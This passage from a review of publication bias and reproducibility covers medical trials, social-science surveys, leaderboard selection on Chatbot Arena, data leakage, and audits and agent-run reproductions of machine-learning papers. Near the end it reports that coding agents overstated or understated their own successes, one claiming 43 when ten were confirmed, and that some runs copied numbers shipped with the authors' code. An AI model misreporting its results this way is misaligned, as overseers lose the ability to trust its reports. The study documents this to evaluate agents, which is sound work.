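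Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations in journals and 0.24 in the FDA data, a gap half as large as for the older drugs. Journal articles matched the FDA's conclusions on seven of the 15 negative trials (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The other eight were unpublished or published with a positive slant. Five of those eight were unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone, whose two positive trials were both published.

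With so few trials, one company's decisions can change the result a lot, so the improvement is uncertain. The design also covers only approved drugs, so it can't show what happened to trials of the drugs that failed.

Social scientists found a similar list in TESS, a program that pays for survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced 221 of the 249 studies that TESS ran from 2002 to 2012. All had passed peer review before the surveys began, and TESS required adequate statistical power, so poor quality probably doesn't explain the missing papers. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Most of the loss happened before any editor was involved, because authors never wrote up 65% of the null results.

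Franco and colleagues asked why, and got detailed answers from 26 authors. Fifteen had assumed that nobody would publish a null result, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples than in the studies that had found nothing.

Reporting of null results has since improved. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who had applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018. The applicants TESS funded left only 28% of their nonsignificant results unwritten and published 46% of them, compared with 75% of their significant results. Part of the change may come from a different definition of a null result. Franco and colleagues put mixed results, half of which were published, in a separate category and classed only 22% of studies as null. Moniz and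 colleagues asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was significant, and 43% of the funded authors said no. Some of those studies would probably have counted as mixed in the earlier work.

Moniz and colleagues also found that, among papers submitted by TESS-funded authors, journals published 82% of those with significant results and 81% of the others. Among applicants whom TESS had turned down and who collected their own data, the figures were 72% and 80%. But authors probably submit only the null results that they think have a chance of being published. Of the TESS-funded authors with nonsignificant results, 15% wrote a paper but never submitted it, while none of those with significant results did this. These acceptance rates therefore do not prove that journals would treat a typical null result the same way as a significant one.

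Published null results are much more common in some fields than in others. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in the abstract. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, since a paper that tests five things and finds one effect will put the effect in its abstract. By contrast, *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* counted 35 fertility-treatment trials in four leading medical journals, and 25 of them had nonsignificant main results. A large trial of a treatment that patients already receive matters to doctors whether or not it finds an effect.

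### Fixing the hypothesis or the outcome in advance

Authors can also publish every study and still hide null results by emphasizing a different outcome. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this in 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers published 30 of the trials before 2000 without registering them first, and the other 25 in 2000 or later after naming the main outcome in a public register. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the later ones (8%).

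Unpublished trials can't explain this, because nearly all trials of this size are published, but the choice of outcome might. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

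Kaplan and Irvin made a before-and-after comparison and do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones.

The earlier trials in Kaplan and Irvin's lists also differed from the later ones in that many measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. This doesn't account for the drop, though. Among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke or heart attack, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

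Registered reports go further than registration. A journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone has the results, so neither the authors nor the editors can choose what to publish based on them. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

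Without bias, the share of positive results would equal statistical power times the share of hypotheses that are true, plus 5% of the share that are false. If power were 80% and about half the hypotheses were true, about 44% of results would be positive. Reaching 96% without bias would require at least 96% power and almost no false hypotheses.

Unpublished studies probably explain only part of the gap. Suppose 44% of a field's studies are positive, and it publishes 60% of those and 20% of the null ones, about the rates Franco and colleagues found for survey experiments. About 70% of its papers would then be positive. The rest of the gap must come from stronger selection against null results, from flexible analysis, or from differences between the hypotheses tested in the two formats. The last possibility is the main weakness of the comparison, because authors choose the format. Someone who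 wants to retest a doubtful finding has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication, so registered reports may contain more false hypotheses than ordinary papers do.

### Indirect tests

Most fields have no list of every study conducted, so statisticians look for signs of bias in the published results. The best-known method is the funnel plot, a graph of each study's estimated effect against its precision. Estimates from large studies should fall close to the true effect, and those from small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of it, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with null results are missing, one side of the wide end will be empty.

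A funnel plot can be lopsided even without publication bias. For example, if the small trials of a treatment recruited the sickest patients, who had the most to gain, while the large trials took everyone, the small trials would show bigger effects even if journals had published them all. Franco and colleagues add that the plot's appearance can change with the measure of precision.

The test can also miss real bias. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that 23 of the 74 older antidepressant trials were unpublished, and all but one of those had negative or questionable results. Yet *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible asymmetry in funnel plots of the published trials for any of the 12 drugs. With only about four published trials per drug, the plots had too few points to show a clear shape.

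Another method is to count the p-values on either side of 0.05. If authors adjust their analyses until p falls below 0.05, or journals reject papers that just miss it, there will be too many p-values slightly below the threshold. But some excess is normal when the effects are real. In studies with 80% power and no bias, p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 are about a quarter more common than those between 0.05 and 0.06. With no true effect, the two ranges are equally common. The expected excess therefore depends on how many studies had real effects and how large the effects were, which nobody knows. Narrower bands reduce the problem but leave fewer p-values to count.

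A test for excess significance checks whether a set of studies succeeded more often than their statistical power would predict. Five experiments with 50% power each will all succeed about 3% of the time, so a paper that reports five successes out of five has probably left something out. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* applied this test to psychology papers. The test requires an estimate of power, which usually has to come from the published effects. If those effects are inflated, the power estimate will be too, and the test will miss some bias. The test can also indicate bias where there is none if the analyst assumes that all the experiments had the same true effect when they did not.

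### Private tests in machine learning

Machine learning has no register of experiments, so nobody can follow a complete set of them from start to finish. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but give no count. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a count for one small area, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. It comes from a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 papers, 93% of which claimed to beat standard numerical methods. Of the papers making that claim, 79% used a weak baseline, which leaves about 16 that beat a strong one. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. The weak baselines suggest that negative results are also rare because researchers compare against methods that are easy to beat.

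The best-documented case of unpublished results in machine learning comes from a leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these contests and found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google had 10 in the first three months of that year, and university labs had none.

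How much this raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported it inconsistently. Their summary says that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while their main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width, which determines the answer, Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each was only about 11 points too high. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models will be 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, too high on average.

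Singh and colleagues also tested the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the gap is only noise because the error bars, at about 20 points, overlap. That is true, but the experiment was meant to show that a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains places on the leaderboard without improving its model.

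In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Much of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that the simulation confuses picking a lucky score, which is a bias, with picking a better model, which is what a benchmark is for.

The operators are right about the distinction, and luck alone is an implausible explanation for 100 points. But a version picked from 27 because Arena's visitors liked it may not be better at anything else. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers get. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the selection, and noted that the hidden scores would help show how well each company builds models.

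Arena also argues that the bias soon vanishes because new votes keep coming in, but if the old votes still count, another 3,000 votes would only halve it. Arena has promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it will label the score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. It also says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew about it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

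Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' prompts, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has 500 fixed prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

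Outsiders can't see how many versions of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculated how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead statistically unconvincing, an approach similar to Rosenthal's file-drawer number. That number depends on how similar the versions are. Versions that get the same questions right and wrong provide fewer independent chances of a lucky score, so 27 related versions may inflate the top score only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones.

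One model led Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would remain statistically significant after adjusting for about 11 unreported versions of the model if the versions were unrelated, and for more if they were similar. Another lead, of 3.01 standard errors, remained significant under every adjustment that Yang and Chen showed, including one for 27 versions that assumes nothing about how similar they are.

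Such leads were rare. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighboring models on an older edition of the leaderboard, and in 391 the higher model's lead was too small to be significant even if its developer had tried only one version. Neighbors on a list of almost 400 models are bound to be close, so we can't conclude much from this about whether the first model is better than the fiftieth.

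## Audits of published machine-learning papers

In an audit, researchers read dozens or hundreds of published papers, sometimes along with the code, and look for known mistakes or work out whether the reported numbers support the claims. They repeat few or none of the experiments, so they can cover a whole conference or subfield.

### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when a model trains on information it would not have in real use, which inflates its test score. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types.

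| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team scores the model on the data it trained on |
| Preparing all the data together | The team copies rare cases to balance the data and then splits it, so copies of one case land in both sets |
| Choosing features on all the data | The team picks the measurements that best predict the outcome, using the test cases too |
| Duplicates | The same case appears in both the training set and the test set |
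| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether a patient takes blood-pressure drugs |
| Training on the future | Some test cases are older than the training cases |
| Related cases | Images of one patient appear in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test set | A study of autism leaves out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

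Kapoor and Narayanan count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, though earlier researchers did not. They do so because it has the same cause as other kinds of leakage, a misleading link between the inputs and the outcome, and the same effect.

A team can easily inflate its test score by choosing features before setting aside the test set. Suppose it has data on 100 people, half of them ill, and 1,000 yes-or-no markers that have nothing to do with the illness. Each marker agrees with the diagnosis for about 50 people, give or take 5. The team keeps the 11 markers that agree best, which by luck match the diagnosis for about 63 people each, and predicts illness by majority vote. It then sets aside 30 people as a test set. The vote is right for about 82% of them, because the team already used their diagnoses to pick the markers. If it had set the 30 aside first and picked markers using only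 the other 70, the test score would average 50%.

The same mistake does less harm in larger samples. With 1,000 people the false score would be about 61%, and with 10,000 about 54%.

The remedy is to make every choice using only the training data. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, describes doing this with nested cross-validation, in which an outer loop holds out one part of the data at a time for scoring and an inner loop chooses the features and settings using only the rest. This takes much more computing, and researchers often skip it. The 2026 review *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* found that teams frequently chose features using the full dataset first.

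Papers in leading journals can contain leakage. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan compiled earlier reviews and counted 294 papers affected by data leakage in 17 fields. The list on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. Almost a quarter of these come from one review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

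For 20 of the 41 reviews, the list also gives the number of papers checked. Those reviewers found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%). The share ranged from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in two small reviews. The overall figure can't be generalized to all science that uses machine learning, because the fields weren't chosen at random and people are more likely to review a field when they suspect trouble. It also depends on what the compilers treat as a flaw. Their 2022 preprint of the same name counted all 62 papers from a review of COVID-19 imaging, but the current list counts only 16.

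Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Their own study of civil-war prediction supports this. Several papers in that field had claimed that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted factors. They found 124 papers in their search, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and shared complete code and data.

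Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12 papers, the same four that claimed complex models were better. Three of the errors involved missing values, which researchers often fill in with estimates based on the rest of the data. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a dataset whose gaps someone had already filled. The fourth team used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Reading the papers would not have revealed any of these errors.

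After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a case of war above a case of peace) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but they raised those of the complex models more because complex models fit misleading patterns more easily.

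Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any significance test or error bars. One of these nine tested its model on data containing only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over four rival models was not statistically significant.

### Small studies with high accuracy

A model that learns from more examples should become more accurate, or at least no less. Researchers plot this as a learning curve, which climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, use a common formula for it:

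accuracy = A + αn^β

where n is the number of people in the sample, A is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited data, and α and β are negative numbers, so the shortfall shrinks as n grows.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, combined 478 studies that used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease or its early stages, and found that studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports the same trend for other conditions, with a correlation between sample size and accuracy of −0.41 in studies of schizophrenia and −0.59 in studies of first episodes of psychosis.

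Small studies had reported that models could tell people with depression from healthy people using brain scans, with accuracies of 80% or more. About 170 people in 49 teams then competed at this task using 2,240 scans, and their models reached only 60% to 65% on a large separate test set. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, trained a standard model on the same data and got 61%. When they tested it on random groups of 20 people, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. When they instead trained models on small groups and tested them on 300 people, no accuracy was higher than about 70%. The small test sets therefore caused the very high scores.

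Noise of this kind lowers scores as often as it raises them, so it can't make small studies look better on average. Selection, such as publication bias, can have that effect. Leakage and repeated use of the test data can too, because they raise scores more in small studies than in large ones, as the example with 1,000 markers showed.

Saidi and colleagues combined these effects in one model. It includes a learning curve, a term for overfitting to the test data and a term for random error, with the last two inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. It also assumes that teams publish only scores above some threshold. In one of the fields they simulated, true accuracy rises from 72% with 50 people to 77% with 1,000. Overfitting adds about 6 points to the smaller study's score and 1.4 to the larger's. With a publication threshold of 80%, published scores average 85% for studies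 of 50 people and 81% for studies of 1,000, so they fall as studies grow even though true accuracy rises.

Saidi and colleagues then ran the model in reverse to estimate from published scores how accurate each kind of diagnosis could become. For Alzheimer's disease the estimate was 88%, close to the 91% that a later study reached with 85,721 samples. For schizophrenia it was 73%, with an interval that just includes the 80% from a study of 1,100 people. The method did worse on autism, where it predicted 87% but a study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model had room to improve. Their method may also not have removed enough of the inflation, but three comparisons are too few to tell.

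The higher accuracy reported by small studies may have a more innocent explanation. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, point out that a small study can recruit similar patients who live nearby and meet strict criteria, while a large one has to accept more varied patients, who are harder to classify. They found that schizophrenia studies with up to 50 people per group could reach 90% accuracy or more, but the best accuracy fell below 70% once groups were larger than 150.

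The more varied patients in larger studies may well account for part of the decline in accuracy. But Flint and colleagues drew their small groups at random from the same pool of people, so the groups were no more uniform than the pool, and some still gave scores of 95%. If small studies owe their accuracy to uniform patients, their scores are correct for those patients but are weak evidence of how well the model would work in an ordinary clinic.

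### Claims to beat existing methods

Most medical-imaging papers that propose a new method claim that it beats the old ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the evidence supports such claims in 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation, which means outlining something in an image, such as an organ or tumor. More than 80% of the papers printed the best score in bold to mark the winning method, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

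In classification papers, the median lead was 0.01, or one point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the winning method was no better than the runner-up, given its lead and the size of the test set. That probability also depends on how often the two models get the same images right, which papers rarely report, so the team estimated it from other datasets. The earlier arithmetic for 500 tasks gives a similar answer for a typical paper. A one-point lead with a standard error of 1.8 points leaves about a 29% chance that the winner is no better, if leads and deficits of every size were equally plausible beforehand.

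This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. It tended to be lower in segmentation papers, even though their median test set had only 62 images, because every pixel in an image provides some information about the model.

The 86% is not the share of claims that are false. A method that scored higher is at least as likely as not to be better, so the probability that any one paper's claim is false is at most 50%. Adding up these probabilities implies that 19% to 38% of the winning methods in classification papers, and 9% to 23% in segmentation papers, were no better than the runner-up. The true shares are probably higher, because the calculation accounts only for luck in the choice of test images, not for weak baselines or picking the best of several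 versions. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that supporting a one-point lead in classification would take at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000.

Larger and fairer comparisons can also rank methods by differences that are within the noise. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical-imaging competitions on Kaggle, where the organizers score every entry on the same hidden data. They compared the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark with the typical change in an entry's score between the competition's two test sets. The lead was larger than this change in only two competitions.

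Leads are much larger in research on simulating fluids, but there the weakness is usually the baseline. Scientists predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, which takes a lot of computing, and many papers claim that a neural network can do it faster. In the review of such papers described in the previous section, 76 claimed to beat standard numerical methods, 79% of them against a weak baseline. For that review, McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted a baseline as weak if the comparison broke either of two rules:

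- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Any standard solver can run faster by giving a rougher answer, so comparing a rough neural network with a precise solver proves little. By that standard, a solver could be far faster than itself.
- Compare with an efficient solver for the equation in question, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than a good one.

Of the 76 papers, 60 broke a rule, two were doubtful and 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

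McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. In nine of them, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one. It beat the neural network in seven of the ten. The most-cited paper in the review had reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than its baseline, but the network was only 7 times faster than the stronger baseline. The second most-cited had reported a network 24 times faster, but it was 10 times slower than the stronger baseline. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems, so the proportion may not hold for the other comparisons.

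They also measured selective reporting. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are known to be much slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, papers that use this technique would mention speed about as often as the 76 that claim to outperform standard solvers. Of those 76, 80% compared speed or computing requirements with those of a standard solver in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 papers on the slower technique, 8% did so in the abstract and 12% anywhere in the paper. Some of those 60 teams may have been interested in something other than speed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

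### Scoring papers against a checklist

Other auditors score each paper against a list of good practices. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) did this for research on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. The team estimated that about 1,585 such experiments were published from 2019 to 2023 and drew 101 at random, which represents the field better than a selection of suspicious papers would. Two people checked each paper for nine kinds of problem. They found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. Later papers were no better than earlier ones.

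| Problem | Papers (of 101) |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
| Misleading measure of performance | 68 |
| Average score given without its spread | 59 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
| Too little detail to reproduce | 42 |
| No clear link to the data | 34 |
| No clear test on data kept out of training | 31 |
| Many significance tests without a correction | 18 |

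Some of these problems matter much more than others. A paywall doesn't make a result wrong, but a model that was never tested on new data may have learned nothing useful. Accuracy can also be very misleading in this field, because few parts of a program have bugs. If 10% do, a model that labels every part bug-free is 90% accurate. Of the 31 papers without a clear test on separate data, seven described their methods too vaguely for the auditors to tell whether they had run one, so some of those seven may have tested properly.

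The auditors also found two papers that were probably fake. One sign was odd wording of the kind that comes from disguising copied text, such as "novel insects" for "new bugs". Both papers were in Scopus, a curated research database, and other researchers had cited them.

Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, used a standard medical checklist to rate 264 studies that diagnose Parkinson's disease with machine learning, and judged 98% to be at high risk of bias. The figure was still 81% when they left out the question about whether the model had been tested on outside patients. A checklist is less useful when nearly every paper fails it, because the ratings can't separate the few serious errors from the many minor ones. The sample favored frequently cited papers, so it may be better or worse than the field as a whole.

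Kapoor and Narayanan warn on their website that a reproducibility failure doesn't mean a claim is wrong, since the claim may hold in narrower circumstances or lack good evidence. To find out how much a flaw matters, researchers have to fix it and recalculate, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for civil war prediction, or test the model on new cases. Researchers have begun to automate code checks, but testing a medical model on outside cases requires new patients. The median accuracy in the Parkinson's studies was 95%, but only 20 of the 264 teams had tested their model on people from a different site or dataset. Pinto Neto and Pinho could directly compare the original and outside scores in ten studies, and the model did worse on the outside patients in eight of them.

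## Attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers

Until coding agents could do much of the work, few teams had rerun the experiments in more than a handful of published papers.

In an early project, *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) tested whether they could obtain and build the code behind 402 papers on databases, operating systems and similar subjects, but not whether it gave the published results. They built it within half an hour for 32% of the papers, and for 48% when they allowed more time. In most of the other cases they never obtained the code.

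Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without using the authors' code, even when it was public. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* gives his reasons for ignoring the code. A paper should contain what its authors learned, so if nobody can get the result without their code, the paper may have left out something essential. A bug in the code may also have improved the result. Raff chose which papers to implement, so his success rate doesn't describe the field as a whole, and some of his 93 failures may be due to one programmer's limited time.

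Sharing code as well as data seems to make a study much easier to reproduce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen et al., 2025) reports attempts to reproduce 30 highly cited studies using whatever material the original researchers had released. Eight needed data or hardware that the team could not get. Of the other 22, the team reproduced six fully and five partly. It had at least partial success with six of the seven studies that shared both code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone. Code was useful even when badly documented, but badly documented data tended to lead to failure.

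The gap between six of seven and five of 15 has a p-value of about 0.06, so this study alone is modest evidence that sharing code helps. Authors who share code may also be more careful. But code settles the many small choices that a paper leaves out, so sharing it probably explains at least part of the difference.

### The Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. Many were students, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around the challenge. In 2019 the NeurIPS conference ran the challenge alongside a code submission policy and a checklist for authors. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the program.

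Reproductions are hard to publish at machine-learning conferences because they offer no new method. The organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge first placed the reports in a journal for reproductions, and since 2023 have placed them in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general journal in the field. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS. The challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, with presentations scheduled for December 10. One is the critique of min-p sampling, which won an award. Two separate teams examined each of two original papers, which gives readers a rare chance to compare reproductions of the same work.

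The challenge doesn't produce a success rate, and any rate calculated from it would mean little because teams choose which papers to test. NeurIPS also argues that papers aren't simply reproducible or irreproducible, and that the most useful reports test specific claims and examine how broadly they hold.

### Agents test a whole conference

In July 2026 Hugging Face and alphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers accepted to ICML, another leading conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. A logbook records the commands an agent ran, the output and a conclusion on each of the paper's main claims. A language model then judged the evidence for each claim.

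At least one claim passed in 51% of the papers, and every claim passed in 12% (266 papers). The judge rated at least one claim as false or in dispute in 23%. Many of the other cases were inconclusive because materials were missing or the agents had run the experiment only on a small scale.

The 51% is a weak result because a paper needed only one successful claim to count. If a paper makes five claims and each independently has only a 13% chance of passing, the paper has about a 50% chance that at least one passes. The average paper also had three logbooks, which gave its claims more chances to both pass and fail.

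The scoring rules shaped the results too. Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for a full reproduction, two for a full falsification and one for a toy-scale test. Refuting a paper earned as many points as confirming it, so agents had no reason to favor either verdict, but participants had a strong reason to cover many papers quickly. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who said they had finished second, recalculated the ranking from the public data and counted 363 logbooks for the leader and 352 for the runner-up, about 19 a day each. The commenter is anonymous, but the figures can be checked.

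The same comment reported 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement about a quantity α that could be as large as 2/3. One agent tested 2/3 and found that the statement failed. Another found that it held at four values from 0.1 to 0.5 and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each fit the evidence in its own logbook. The first test was better because a single exception refutes a general statement, even if the statement holds at four other values.

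Abid reports that the agents found several serious errors, which people then confirmed. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness. In another, the code trained the model on a different loss function from the one in the theory. In a third, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, distorted the evaluation. Some authors have begun to correct their papers.

The agents also made errors. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification and found that some were wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a claim that the organizers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units.

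### The 168 best-rated papers

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to check all 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. Its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each claim. For 34 papers, it reproduced more than 40% of the claims, and for eight of those it reproduced more than 80%.

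Two Chinese technology articles give different totals for these counts. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) uses the 105 papers that SAI managed to rerun. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) uses the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. 程 also counts 58 failures, which is 92 minus 34, so 92 is probably the right total. With that total, 9% of the papers are above the 80% mark, compared with 8% if the total is 105.

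The score depends much more on which experiments are counted. SAI's median score was 28% to 30% of a paper's claims, but rose to 42% to 50% when SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or did not have the hardware for. 机器之心 reports that fully rerunning a paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. It would cost more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for one.

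### One result per paper

Salunkhe and colleagues built a more controlled test from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one number in advance, usually from the least computationally demanding experiment that supports the main claim, and set how close an agent's result had to be to it. They gave each agent enough computing time for the experiment. Four agents tried every paper once, and a separate language model graded the logs and output, not the agents' own reports.

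The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% where the authors had released no trained model, so that the agent had to train one, and 15% where there was no code. This agrees with Gundersen and colleagues' finding about sharing, although here too the authors decided what to release, so the groups may differ in other ways. With only 33 or 34 papers in each group, the 95% interval for the 41% runs from about 26% to 58%.

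Computing power was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowance. The agents mostly stopped too early or did the wrong thing. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 372 of the 400 runs by outcome:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
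| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Tested the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the authors' code | 9 |

About three quarters of the classified failures were therefore errors in carrying out the work, which are weak evidence about the papers. The remaining 76 runs are harder to interpret. Nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper caused the mismatch.

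The agents' own reports of success were unreliable, erring both too high and too low. One agent reported 43 successes, of which the grader confirmed ten. The strongest agent reported 19, but the grader counted 27. The grader's scores agreed well, though not perfectly, with those of people who scored the same runs.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the rates don't show what the best agents of 2026 can do. Agents have improved quickly on such tests, and CORE-Bench, where they rerun code that is already known to work, is close to solved. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 20 ICML papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21% of the available credit on average.

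### Automated audits of code

Agents can also read a paper's code and compare it with the text, which takes far fewer resources than rerunning the experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. Their system, AuditOwl, traces each result to the code that should have produced it. A second pass then tries to refute each problem the first pass found.

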